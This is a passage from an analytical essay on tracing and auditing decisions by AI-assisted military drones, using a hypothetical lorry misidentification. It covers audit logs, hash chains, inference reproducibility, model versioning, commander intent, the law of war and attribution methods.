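A broader UN regulation on automated driving, which UN News (2026) reported in June, also requires data storage. In GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, the stored data combine time-stamped events with continuous measurements, including sensor information, from around a trigger such as a collision. Under a correction to the draft in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the vehicle must also store pictures from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it. The regulation is not yet in force. According to the United Nations (2026), it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of 30 July. Another report on GlobalAutoRegs notes that Sweden has asked whether the storage rules in Regulation 157 will be aligned with the newer ones.

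Fourteen seconds of the drone's uncompressed video would take 2.6 gigabytes, which is easy to store. It is harder to choose which events should trigger the system to save a recording. *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), by the carmakers' and suppliers' associations OICA and CLEPA, argues that several of the proposed triggers for lorries and buses are unreliable signs of a crash. Sudden braking, for example, occurs too often for a vehicle to store the data for months. The industry has an interest in lighter requirements, but the objection is sensible, since recordings of hard braking may fill the memory and leave no room for data from a crash.

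A drone that saves video only when it detects a target, the most obvious trigger, would have no video of a tank it missed. Setting a lower detection threshold for saving video than for marking a target would help, as would saving a few randomly chosen seconds from every minute. Supervisors should also be able to trigger a recording by hand, so that there is data on cancelled attacks.

### Lost links and lost drones

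A drone may fly out of radio range, crash, burn or land in enemy hands. A small drone cannot carry the armoured casing of an aircraft's recorder, so it should transmit the most important data early. The scores, settings and mission parameters for one mark fit into a few kilobytes. A full-resolution cut-out of the lorry, at 30 × 12 pixels and 3 bytes each, takes up 1,080 bytes, which even a poor link can carry. People could see a lorry in the cut-out, but they could not replay the decision from it, because the detector processed the whole frame.

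In case an enemy captures the drone, it should encrypt each record with a public key, while the private key needed to decrypt the record stays at headquarters. An enemy who reads the stored records then finds only scrambled data. Engineers still have to protect the frames and parameters in the drone's working memory, and someone has to keep the private key safe for as long as investigators might need it.

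### How a chain of hashes exposes a change

An army that investigates itself needs a way to show that nobody edited the log. The robot recorder's draft standard uses a non-cryptographic checksum, which catches accidental damage but can't rule out deliberate edits, because anyone who changes an entry can compute a new checksum to match.

A hash chain makes each entry depend on all the entries before it. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) describe a version for organisations that use language models. Their software takes the new entry together with the hash of the previous one and computes a SHA-256 hash from both:

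new hash = SHA-256 (new entry + previous hash)

The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses the fixed word "GENESIS". To check the log, an auditor starts there, recomputes each hash and compares it with the stored value.

In a toy version, each hash is the last two digits of 7 × previous hash + entry, starting from 10. If the entries are the scores 64, 66 and 61, the hashes are 34, 04 and 89. If someone later changes the first score to 58, to make it look as if the lorry fell below the threshold, the hashes become 28, 62 and 95, all different from the stored values. With two digits, a forger could easily find another entry that gives the same hash, but nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.

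A hash chain alone can't quite prove that nobody has altered or cut short the log, although Ojewale and colleagues write that auditors can confirm this by replaying the chain. The hash formula is public, so someone who can rewrite the whole file can change the score and recompute every later hash. Someone can also delete the last ten minutes and leave a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues offer the remedies as options for stronger systems.

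One remedy is to sign each hash digitally, using a private key held in a protected chip in the drone. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature, but creating one requires the private key. The other remedy is to send the latest hash regularly to someone outside the unit, such as a military prosecutor. At 32 bytes a second, a three-hour patrol sends only 346 kilobytes. The prosecutor learns nothing about the patrol from the hashes, but can later check that the log still produces them. If the link fails, the drone keeps extending the chain and sends the latest hash when it reconnects. Until then, only the signatures protect the entries recorded since the last hash was sent.

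Signing and chaining log entries doesn't make them true. If an enemy transmits false satellite signals that make a drone calculate its position as two kilometres too far east, the drone will sign and chain the wrong coordinates. In a fictional case that Winfield, Winkle and colleagues work through, a cleaner's disinfectant has damaged a care robot's sensors, so the log contains faulty sensor data and no record of an old woman's fall. In the draft standard's own sample log, a "Run" command has a time about eleven seconds earlier than the entry before it, and a hash chain would have preserved that error.

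A valid signature shows only that someone used a particular key. If three operators share a login, investigators cannot tell from the log which of them drew the polygon. The chain also cannot reveal an event that the software never recorded. Investigators need independent evidence, such as another drone's video or the ground station's log, to detect a false or missing entry.

### Following a decision through several systems

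The drone's record ends when the symbol appears on the operator's screen, but the symbol may then be sent to a shared map, a headquarters database and an artillery unit. The legal and computing researchers Jatinder Singh, Jennifer Cobbe and Chris Norval use the term decision provenance for records that cover this whole path. As Bekavac and Mayer (2026) summarise the idea, accountability requires tracing a decision's inputs, nature and later effects across systems and organisations. These records are useful even before any inquiry, because if the operator notices that the vehicle is a lorry, the army can find everyone who received the symbol and withdraw it.

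Bekavac and Mayer show how such a trace can fail in practice. The social network X has published much of the code that chooses posts for its users, about 615,000 lines. Bekavac and Mayer traced each decision back from the finished timeline and reached 13 dead ends, where the running code depends on a model, service, list or setting that X did not release. For example, the code multiplies the score of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75, but X can set another value in production. Similarly, the drone's code could contain a threshold of 0.60 while a settings file on the aircraft sets it to 0.55. Bekavac and Mayer also found 36 references to settings in old code that the current system no longer reaches. An auditor who only searched the files could have mistaken these for live code.

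The design by Ojewale and colleagues uses shared identifiers to link the records of different organisations. Every entry names the model, dataset and deployment it concerns, so an auditor can combine entries from several companies into one timeline. To keep its data secret, a company can publish a signed reference to an entry and a hash of the file. In the drone example, the supplier could publish the hash of the detector's training set without releasing the pictures. If the supplier later handed over the files, an investigator could check them against the hash, though a match alone would not prove that the detector was trained on them.

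The same log records human decisions, such as approvals and waivers of normal checks, with the person responsible, the reason and the scope. Ojewale and colleagues built a small working version to show that this is feasible, but they did not test it in a real investigation. They acknowledge that an audit trail establishes the order of events but does not show that one caused another.

### Why a rerun can give a different answer

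With a complete record, replay seems simple, since the same numbers go into the same formula. But computers store numbers with limited precision, and this makes the order of an addition matter. In double precision, a common format with about 16 significant decimal digits:

(10^16 − 10^16) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

10^16 + (−10^16 + 1) = 10^16 − 10^16 = 0

At this size the format can represent only even whole numbers. The exact value of −10^16 + 1 is odd, so the computer rounds it to −10^16.

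A neural network adds up a very large number of products, often in formats that keep few digits. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum into parts, computes them at the same time and combines the results. A different split can change the last digits of the total. This hardly matters for the lorry, whose score of 0.64 is well above the 0.60 threshold. But a vehicle that scored 0.6000001 on the drone might score 0.5999999 on the investigator's computer, and the replay would not mark it.

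Small rounding differences can grow in language models, which suppliers already offer to armed forces for analysis and planning. These models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If rounding changes which of two almost equally likely tokens a model picks, all the text that follows can change.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the same prompt 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, to 0, so that it always took the most probable one. They still got 80 different answers. According to *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens and then diverged.

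Thinking Machines found that when a language model answers the same request differently, it is usually because the server processed the request in a batch of a different size. A server groups requests from different users into batches, and its software splits the sums differently depending on the size of the batch. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. According to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, this also happens on other types of processor. Many engineers had blamed processor cores that finish in an unpredictable order, but that is usually not the cause, because the standard operations in a language model give the same result each time they process the same batch.

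The remedy was to rewrite three basic operations so that they add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that all 1,000 answers were identical after this change. In a separate timing test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one, about 62% longer than normal.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) soon reported a smaller average slowdown of 34.35%, though on different workloads. LMSYS had built the method into SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. In tests with 50 trials, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode always produced one. The method did not yet work for models that send each token through only some of their parts, or for models spread over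 more than two processors. LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

Saving the random seed does not replace this fix. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the random choice of tokens but does not affect rounding. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) tested OpenAI's public service with fixed seeds over thousands of answers and still found occasional differences, concentrated at a few positions in the text.

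Changing the hardware can also prevent an exact replay. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites an experiment with twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. Across them, a model's accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9%, and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens. The operations that Thinking Machines rewrote give identical results only within one family of processors. *DiFR* (2025) concludes that a checker can demand an exact match if the model, software and device stay the same, but that real services often vary all three.

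A drone's decision is easier to replay than a busy server's because the drone has one known processor and its detector can take one frame at a time, without interference from other users' requests. Investigators could reintroduce the problem if they saved time by replaying the patrol in groups of 64 frames on an office computer. They should use the same type of onboard computer and feed it one frame at a time. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact reproducibility of large models a tractable engineering problem. That seems right for equipment the army owns, but too optimistic for a language model that runs on a supplier's servers, where the army may not know which processor handled its request.

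If a rerun cannot match the original result exactly, investigators should decide how much difference to allow before they run it, because afterwards they would be tempted to accept any result. A tolerance of 0.0001 in the score would allow for rounding errors but still reveal most cases where the wrong model version was used.

### Models that change in the field

Armies will want to update detectors often, for instance when the enemy starts painting its vehicles differently. Some drones may be out of contact when the update goes out, so two aircraft on the same patrol can run different versions. A list at headquarters of which version each drone should have is therefore not enough. Each drone needs to hash the weights it actually loads and log the result at every start and after every update.

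The inquiry can compare that hash with the one in the last approval. In the lorry case, this would reveal the overnight switch from version 12 to version 13. Software can make the same comparison before take-off. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that rules for high-risk systems could require a logged approval before any new version goes into use, and a drone could be programmed not to take off without one.

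Someone also has to keep the old versions, because a file cannot be recovered from its hash. This takes little storage. A detector with 47 million four-byte weights takes up 188 megabytes, about as much as one second of the camera's uncompressed video. Replay may also require the old software and a working example of the old onboard computer, which are harder to keep.

With archived versions, investigators can run the frame from 06:12 through version 12 and see whether it would also have marked the lorry. This works well only for single frames, because the drone circled after its first detection. If version 12 had detected nothing, the drone would have flown straight on and recorded different pictures.

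A model on a supplier's servers may change without the army doing anything. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, warn that a supplier can alter the model, its safety filters or the terms of access, and that the user may then be unable to reconstruct why the system suppressed or refused an output. They propose that the state run its own layer of software around the supplier's model. This layer would log the model version, the prompts, the rules triggered and every human intervention, and let the army stay on a fixed version or return to an earlier one. The proposal is conceptual and untested. It also depends on the contract, because an army cannot return to a version that the supplier has deleted.

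The hardest case is a model that continues to learn during a mission, because its weights at 06:12 may never exist again. The drone could save a copy every ten minutes, which would take 3.4 gigabytes over three hours, but the exact weights between copies would be missing. To recover them, investigators would have to replay the learning with the same data in the same order. LMSYS has shown that this is possible for a language model on servers, where two separate training runs produced identical curves after the engineers fixed every source of variation they knew of. For a drone, it would be simpler to collect data in flight, then train the next version on the ground, where people can test and approve it before it is loaded.

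## Linking actions to mission orders and military objectives

By replaying the frame from 06:12, investigators can see that the detector gave the lorry a score of 0.64 and that the planner's rule was then triggered. They still have to connect the mark to the commander's aim and find out whether the law would have allowed anyone to attack the lorry. People put the commander's aim into increasingly specific words, and eventually into numbers, before the system marks anything. Software can store the words and numbers, but not what people meant by the words.

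### From the goal of an operation to a mark

Suppose a brigade has to keep a bridge open for supply convoys until Thursday. Its commander expects enemy tanks to approach across the farmland and orders the patrol. Higher authorities set the rules of engagement, which tell forces when, where and against whom they may use force. In this case, drones may only mark vehicles, and forces may attack only after an officer has identified the target. An operator then sets the mission parameters.

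| Link | The lorry case | What its record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Goal of the operation | Keep the bridge open until Thursday | Whether the patrol was a good way to achieve it |
| Rules of engagement | Attack a vehicle only after an officer has identified it | How sure the officer has to be |
| Approved area and targets | The farmland, enemy armoured vehicles | Whether anyone thought about farm traffic |
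| Order | Patrol from five to eight and mark armoured vehicles | Whether a burnt-out tank counts |
| Mission parameters | Polygon, time window, class "armoured vehicle", action "mark" | Whether the detector's class matches the commander's term |
| Machine action | Symbol on the screen at 06:12:08 | Why the lorry scored 0.64 |

The order specifies enemy tanks, but the detector has no "enemy" class. It would also mark the brigade's own tanks, so whoever looks at the symbol has to notice when a marked tank is friendly.

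According to the log, the planner followed its instructions for an armoured vehicle, but the marked vehicle was a lorry that had nothing to do with the bridge. The chain still seems to be in order when read from the bottom up, because the mark complied with the parameters, the parameters matched the order, and the order served the goal.

In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, Work (2021), a former US deputy secretary of defense, proposes that the upper part of such a chain contain the objectives, methods, rules of engagement, special instructions and express limitations that the chain of command should set for every use of these weapons. He would require a person to decide to start any sequence that may kill, but would let the weapon complete it alone within authorised limits of space and time. This is a think-tank proposal, not official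 doctrine.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) summarises the chain that Australia has described to the UN as its own. It starts with law, policy and design, followed by testing and legal review. Next come strategic guidance from government and military leaders and the choice of weapons and their operating parameters, and then the government approves the deployment. The last stage, the decision to use the weapon, covers rules of engagement, targeting permissions and, again, operating parameters. Australia requires an auditable trail of decisions, so an inquiry there could in principle trace the lorry's mark past the operator to the people who accepted the detector.

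Limits on area, time and target type, which the UN draft of December 2025 also contains, are much older than today's detectors. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States developed a small flying weapon called LOCAAS to hunt mobile missile launchers. According to Work, it could fly up to 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles and destroy any object whose signature matched its library of approved targets. It did well in tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they feared unintended attacks, especially in larger areas and on longer missions. Their fear was reasonable, because mission parameters limit where and when a weapon can make a mistake but don't prevent it from misidentifying objects within those limits, such as mistaking a lorry for a missile launcher.

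### Two meanings of "military objective"

In planning, a military objective is the goal of an operation, such as keeping the bridge open. In the law of war, it is something that forces may lawfully attack. Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, sets two conditions for objects, and both must hold:

1. The object makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use.
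2. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

The United States has not ratified this protocol, but it has joined the UN convention's amended protocol on mines, which uses the same definition.

An attack can serve the planning goal and still fail the legal test. If the brigade destroyed every vehicle on the farm road, no tank would get through unnoticed, and the bridge would probably be safer. But a lorry carrying cabbages would still not be a military objective, because it contributes nothing to the enemy's military action.

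A target can also be lawful without being part of the mission. An enemy ammunition depot forty kilometres away may well pass the legal test, but destroying it wouldn't help protect the bridge, and the brigade may have no authority to attack it. The bridge itself could be a lawful target for either side because military convoys use it, but the brigade's orders are to protect it. An investigator therefore can't infer that an attack was lawful from a record linking it to the operation's goal, or that anyone ordered it from a legal finding.

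The detector's classes don't settle the legal question either. A detector might correctly score a burnt-out tank 0.97 for "armoured vehicle", but destroying a wreck usually offers no military advantage. If the lorry were carrying shells to an enemy battery, its use would make it a military objective, but "lorry" would still be the correct label. The phrase "in the circumstances at the time" is especially hard to apply in software, because identical frames can show a lawful target one day and an unlawful one the next.

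Passing the test does not by itself make an attack lawful. The attacker must also take precautions and must not cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. If there is doubt about whether an object that normally serves civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, contributes to military action, Article 52(3) requires the attacker to presume that it does not. The protocol does not define doubt as a percentage, so a score of 0.64 alone cannot determine whether this presumption applies.

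Article 52 did not directly govern the drone's marking of the vehicle, because marking is not an attack. It would apply when an artillery officer decided whether to fire at the vehicle the drone had marked. According to work on the subject, only people can make such legal determinations, and they need enough information about the target, the surroundings and the system's expected performance to do so. A useful record would contain the officer's reasons for regarding the vehicle as a military objective, the time, and what was on the screen. If the log holds only "armoured vehicle, 0.64, approved", an inquiry can tell that the officer accepted the detector's label, but not whether anyone applied the legal test.

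### Where intent turns into numbers

The detector has no information about the goal of keeping the bridge open. Training only lowers the average penalty on the labelled pictures, and the formula for that penalty has no term for a bridge, a convoy or a farmer. The formula can also give the same penalty to errors that people consider very different in seriousness. The detector gave 0.31 to the right label for the lorry, which in training would have received a penalty of 1.17. A tank that got only 0.31 for "armoured vehicle" would have received the same penalty. A commander may think shelling a farmer is far worse than overlooking a tank, or the opposite if the bridge is about to fall.

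Engineers can build such a preference into the training. If they multiply the penalty for lorries by five, the same mistake carries a penalty of 5.86, and training will push the program harder to avoid it. But someone has to choose the multiplier. It will probably be an engineer at the supplier, years before the patrol, and the commander may never learn of the choice.

The threshold contains a similar judgement. Suppose a false mark does harm F, a missed tank does harm M, and the score p is the true probability that the object is an armoured vehicle. Marking the object then has an expected harm of (1 − p) × F, and ignoring it has an expected harm of p × M. Marking is the better choice when

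p > F / (F + M)

A threshold of 0.60 fits this rule if a false mark is one and a half times as bad as a missed tank. That ratio may be sensible when the only result is a symbol that an officer will check. If the drone were armed and its owners considered a wrong attack fifty times as bad as a missed tank, the threshold would have to be 0.98. Whoever typed 0.60 decided how much risk was acceptable, perhaps without noticing, and a commander should make that decision. Engineers can trace this link easily if they record who chose the number, for what kind of action and on what grounds.

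The calculation assumes that a score of 0.64 means a 64% chance, which is often untrue. Devitt gives the example of a ground vehicle whose sensor reports with 95% confidence that an enemy truck is ahead. The figure describes how well the input fits what the model learned to optimise, which may not match the world. A commander might reasonably rely on it in good light, with objects like those in the training data. In fog the model may classify every vehicle as a truck, and an enemy can fool it with cardboard cut-outs of wheels, but the log would still contain 95%.

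### Why a requirement stops at the whole network

Safety engineers use requirements tracing to connect goals to components. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote a set of safety case templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, in which they examined how far this method works for learned components. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Each requirement in it should trace up to a documented user need, and down to the part of the design that fulfils it and the tests that check it.

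This works well for the drone's planner. The requirement "mark only inside the approved area" is linked to the few lines of code that check whether a position is inside the polygon, and to a test with a vehicle just outside the boundary. If the test fails, an engineer knows which lines to repair.

The requirement "tell lorries from armoured vehicles" cannot be traced to specific lines of code. Bloomfield and colleagues find that a requirement like this may trace only to an entire neural network or a broad set of training data. If several networks vote on the answer, it may trace to all of them.

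Engineers specify a learned component by supplying labelled pictures, rather than by writing down rules such as "a lorry has no turret". Bloomfield and colleagues therefore treat the training data as the detailed functional requirements. They compare the data to a design model from which a program generates code. In training, however, the pictures jointly shape the weights, and no part of the trained component corresponds to one picture or one requirement.

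Engineers can still sort the data by hazard. They could collect five hundred pictures of lorries under tarpaulins, label the group "civilian vehicle taken for military", and set some aside for testing. An auditor could then see that the engineers had foreseen the problem and checked for it. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that this may not give confidence that the network fully covers such cases, because engineers probably cannot trace the cases to a specific response or to lines of code.

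One way to reduce this problem is to have ordinary code meet more of the requirements. Bloomfield and colleagues expect conventional components to compensate for some weaknesses of learned ones, and provide a template for a safety monitor that checks the system's surroundings, health and behaviour. The drone's monitor could block marks on anything less than forty pixels long. This requirement would trace to a single line of code, and it would have prevented the mark on the lorry, which was thirty pixels long. It would also have prevented the drone from marking a real tank at that distance, so the brigade would have to fly the drone lower or accept missing some tanks.

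The templates cover an unarmed surveillance drone and a transport vehicle, but not the law and ethics of weapons. Experts reviewed them in workshops, but Bloomfield and colleagues had not yet applied them to a specific vehicle.

### What engineers say about lost links

The interviews in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* suggest that practitioners know this problem. Between December 2021 and April 2022, the researchers held seven group interviews with 19 people from five companies that work on perception for automated driving. Breaking requirements down into smaller ones came up in every interview, and about 90% of the participants discussed it. Seven participants, in four of the interviews, raised traceability.

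One participant described starting with a goal such as no more than one collision in a billion hours and dividing it among the parts of the system. This becomes difficult at the learned component. Another participant could estimate from a car's function how accurate its perception had to be, but not how precisely people had to draw boxes around objects in the training pictures. The developers had to translate one requirement into the other, and with so many translations "it is easy for things to get lost somewhere". A third participant could measure the sharpness of a camera image exactly but found that its effect on a model's performance was "not at all linear".

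Meaning can also change when people label the data. One participant reported that annotators had to label whether a vehicle was in the car's own lane, and became confused when somebody was changing lanes. Annotators for the drone would similarly have to decide whether a tank on a transporter or a wreck counts as an armoured vehicle. Their answers affect what the detector classifies as an armoured vehicle, and neither the commander nor the operator is likely to have seen them. The labelling instructions therefore belong in the provenance record alongside the pictures.

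Several participants wanted trace links to cover more than code and requirements. One said it was important to know exactly which data a model had been trained on, and called traceability throughout development "something we aim for". Another wanted to trace a fault back to a safety goal and the driving scenario behind it.

The researchers recruited participants through open calls to the Swedish car industry and through personal contacts, so seven out of 19 is weak evidence of how common the problem is. People interviewed in a group also tend to repeat what others have mentioned. The interviews include no count of faults that engineers failed to trace, but they do show that experienced engineers in a well-funded civilian industry, with strong reasons to find faults, struggle to carry a requirement through to the data. Armies are unlikely to find it easier, because their goals change from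 week to week.

### Signing a directive in advance

If much of the commander's intent is lost before it reaches the machine, one remedy is to write more of it down. Devitt proposes an "advance control directive" for systems that act too fast for people to follow or that operate out of contact with them. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they want if they can no longer decide for themselves.

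Well before the mission, a commander works through possible situations in a simulation with lawyers, engineers, decision scientists and experienced operators. The simulation slows down fast systems, such as defences against cyberattacks, so that people can consider each decision. It speeds up slow ones, such as an underwater vehicle on a long patrol, so that people don't lose concentration. The team then decides what the system may do and under which conditions, and the commander signs the decision.

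Devitt lists nine things that a directive might contain:

- a description of the system, including its sensors and weaknesses
- the terrain, weather and other conditions for its use
- the authorised types of mission and their parameters
- legal obligations and other governing rules
- the commander's goals, risk preferences, values and direction
- who answers for functions that the manufacturer designed and for behaviour that the commander authorised
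- safety procedures
- plans for recovering a damaged system
- records of internal processes and surroundings for a later review

The fifth item would help most with the lorry. If the commander had written that one false mark in ten was acceptable, engineers could have derived a threshold from test results, and an inquiry could compare that threshold with the commander's figure. The sixth item would separate the supplier's responsibility for the detector from the commander's responsibility for using it over farmland.

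The system would compare its sensor data with the scenarios in the directive, carry out the actions authorised for them, and hand over its record once contact resumes. However, the drone would use the same detector to decide which scenario it was in, so after mistaking the lorry for an armoured vehicle, it would correctly follow the instructions for armoured vehicles. A directive records what the commander wanted in each situation, but it cannot ensure that the drone recognises the situation.

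Devitt acknowledges that the medical precedent is not encouraging either. Much evidence indicates that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illnesses develop in ways nobody planned for. Devitt replies that engineers can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that it cannot change its mind about the agreement. This is a fair point about predictability, but doctors can notice when a patient's case is not the one the document describes, and human subordinates can do the same with an order. Devitt recalls the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed plan nearly led the British into disaster.

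A signature also means little if the commander did not know what it covered. Devitt argues that someone who received only partial information cannot bear full moral responsibility, much as a patient who was given misleading advice cannot give valid consent. The record should therefore include the briefing papers. Senior officers would need at least a summary of the main decision points, while the commander who signs would need to know the system intimately.

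Nobody has tested the directive, but Devitt presents wargame software, which degrades sensor readings and delays messages, as a sign that suitable simulations are feasible.

### Building the law into a targeting aid

Athena AI, an Australian decision-support system described in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022), is further along because engineers have built it. To identify people and objects that forces are not allowed to attack, its classifier searches for non-combatants, protected symbols, and signs of surrender or injury, and alerts the operator when it finds them.

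The team began with scenarios from a former military legal officer. Academics, defence scientists and industry reviewed them. Each scenario involved a hard decision based on limited intelligence and included the elements that the law of war requires people to consider. Philosophers, lawyers and human-factors specialists then discussed how software could support these decisions. The result was a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months based on changes in the law and the performance of the networks. A risk matrix lists each ethical risk, the action to reduce it, the person responsible and the deadline.

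According to Roberson and colleagues, the team can trace every network back to its training data, its training parameters, its results on unseen footage and the requirements it had to pass. The operator can see the system's confidence and the probability of blast damage. An inquiry could thus establish which legal concern led to a particular warning function, who approved it and which data the network learned from. The gap that Bloomfield and colleagues describe would remain, because all these links lead to a network as a whole.

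Searching for protected people and objects fits the law better than searching for targets, up to a point. If the system recognises a red cross on a roof, the operator gets a warning and a reason that a lawyer would accept. The absence of a warning is much less informative. The system might give no warning about a civilian lorry if it has no protected symbol, its driver sits in a dark cab, and nobody is surrendering. A log entry reading "no protected object found" must not replace the test for military objectives in Article 52(2).

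Roberson and colleagues report no test results and describe evaluations by Australian defence scientists and a university as still under way. They wrote about their own project, and one of them works for the company. Their account shows that a team can turn legal rules into software requirements and document the process, but without an error rate it cannot show that operators protect civilians better with Athena AI than without it.

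### Authorising a mission or each action

Wei and Shu's state-run software layer, described earlier as protection against changes by a supplier, would also mark the point at which analysis becomes action. Their design has six layers. One takes in data and records its source, and another holds the replaceable models. A third, the state-run one, distributes tasks and applies confidence limits. Above it are layers for rules and human review, for authorisation, and for keeping logs and restoring earlier versions.

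In this design, models may return only structured findings, never commands. For the lorry, the detector would pass on a position and the scores 0.64 and 0.31. The state's software would classify the case as ambiguous and send it to a more senior reviewer, who could reject it without disrupting the rest of the process. Model output could not directly trigger an attack, because a designated person would have to authorise it. The log would then link a named officer to this lorry.

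A directive of the kind Devitt proposes creates a looser link. The commander authorises action against a class of objects in an area, possibly days ahead, and has never seen the lorry. Work considers this sufficient as long as the attack belongs to a sequence that a person deliberately started. In Work's view, requiring a person to approve each attack can be impractical. The American CBU-105 bomb releases 40 submunitions, each of which finds its own armoured vehicle within seconds, so individual approval would take 40 operators.

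That example is convincing when the system spends a few seconds over a group of tanks that a person has just selected. It is less convincing for a three-hour patrol over farmland, where the commander cannot know who will drive past. The longer the time and the larger the area between authorisation and action, the less can be learned from a signature about any single target.

Devitt warns that people can lose awareness of the situation and real influence over decisions, yet still take the blame because they are nominally in charge. An officer who has to approve each symbol individually, one every ten seconds, would be in that position. Wei and Shu's architecture records who approved each action, but whether that person had time to judge it depends on staffing and pace. The design is untested, so there is no evidence yet of how reviewers would perform in it.

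### When a complete record is not a justification

Azarang argues that a linked record can show how things relate without showing that a decision was justified. Azarang uses "justifiability" to mean whether the evidence available at the time permitted the next step. A justifiability check can return "no", whereas a trace only describes what happened.

The argument starts from a real software project whose release process approved a new version after automated tests. In all 14 records of test evidence, the field that should have identified the tested system was empty, and none of the process's own checks detected this. As a result, nothing showed that the evidence was about the system that went into use.

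Azarang sets four conditions for putting a version into use. For the drone, they would be roughly these:

1. The detector file on the drone is the one that the army tested.
2. The settings that affect its behaviour, such as the threshold, are also the tested ones.
3. The test results come from this combination and not from an earlier one.
4. An entitled person approved this combination for this use, after the evidence existed.

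If the army had tested and approved only version 12, then version 13, which a technician loaded overnight, fails the first, third and fourth conditions. The order of events matters because an approval given before the tests cannot be based on their results. Azarang found that 13 of 20 software delivery platforms and 8 of 27 platforms for AI models and agents record approvals by default, but that none checks whether the approval came after the evidence.

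A smaller study examined 30 public software projects. Azarang chose 15 of them because they used tools that tie a release to evidence of its origin. Outsiders could check this tie on the release pages of only seven, and it held in five. Azarang, the sole author, used language models for the grading, and the projects are civilian, so the figures are not direct evidence about armies. They do illustrate that an organisation can adopt such tools and still leave outsiders unable to verify a release's origin.

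The distinction between a link and a justification is sound, but Azarang's check covers only part of what people usually mean by "justified". It compares records and, as Azarang says, does not establish whether an approval reflected real consideration or was a ritual. Suppose the army had tested version 12 only on desert footage, and the right colonel had approved it for "ground surveillance" the following day. All four conditions would hold, the drone would take off, and it might still mark the lorry. To criticise that approval, someone has to know that farmland differs from desert and that the colonel should have asked about the difference.

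The same limit applies to questions of intent. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) reports two opposing views, drawn from research and discussions with experts. One is that complex code makes it harder to trace harm to anybody's intent. The other is that a weapon carries out what its users programmed, so its settings make their intent easier to establish.

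Each view applies to part of the drone example. The polygon and the target list are good evidence that the operator wanted to find armoured vehicles on that farmland, but they don't show what the operator knew about the risk to lorries. That knowledge depends on manuals, training and test reports. If a report had warned that one mark in ten over farmland was a civilian vehicle, a record of who opened the report would matter more to an investigator than the detector's weights.

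Even that record might not settle who is guilty of what. Bo and colleagues note that lawyers disagree on whether recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustified risk) is enough for a war crime. It is also unclear how responsibility is divided among developers, buyers, commanders and operators. Bo and colleagues recommend that states set out in advance who must do what, when and where. Without such a scheme, an inquiry might find that the engineer who chose 0.60, the colonel who approved the detector and the operator who drew the polygon each assumed someone else would consider the lorries.

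## Mathematical limits on tracing a learned component

Suppose the inquiry into the lorry has a perfect record, including every training picture, and a replay reproduces the detector's score of 0.64. The inquiry still has to find out which parts of the frame produced that score and which training pictures made the detector respond that way. Input attribution addresses the first question by assigning each part of an input a share in the model's output. Training-data attribution addresses the second by estimating how the output would change if particular training examples were removed or altered. There are mathematical limits to what either method can show, and one of these limits appears even in a device much simpler than a neural network.

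### Two sensors and one alarm

An alarm sounds if sensor A or sensor B fires, and one night both fire. To find the cause, an engineer checks whether the alarm would still have sounded without each sensor. It would have, because the other sensor also fired. Each sensor therefore scores 0, as if neither had contributed to the alarm. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined. More data would not help, because the engineer already knows the wiring and both signals.

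The Shapley value gives a different answer. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1951 as a fair way to divide a joint gain or cost among players. The players join one at a time in a random order, and each is credited with the change in the outcome when it joins. A player's share is its average credit over all possible orders:

share of player i = average of [outcome with i and everyone before i − outcome with only those before i]

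The alarm's two sensors, A and B, can join in either order. If A joins first, it changes the outcome from 0 (silence) to 1 (alarm), and B then adds nothing. If B joins first, the contributions are reversed. Each sensor's average contribution is one half.

Both answers are defensible because they answer different questions. For a technician who wants to stop false alarms, the zeros correctly show that repairing just one sensor would not have prevented this alarm. An insurer who wants to split the cost of a false alarm between two manufacturers needs shares that add up to the whole. The Shapley value is the only method whose shares always add up this way and also meet three other conditions: interchangeable players get equal shares, a player that never changes anything gets 0, and each player's share in two combined games is the sum of its shares in the separate games.

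The Shapley value also does not distinguish an alarm that either sensor can trigger from one that sounds only when both fire. When both are needed, whichever sensor is added second gets the full credit, so the average is again one half each. Removing one sensor at a time does distinguish the two alarms, since each sensor scores 1 if both are needed and 0 if either is enough.

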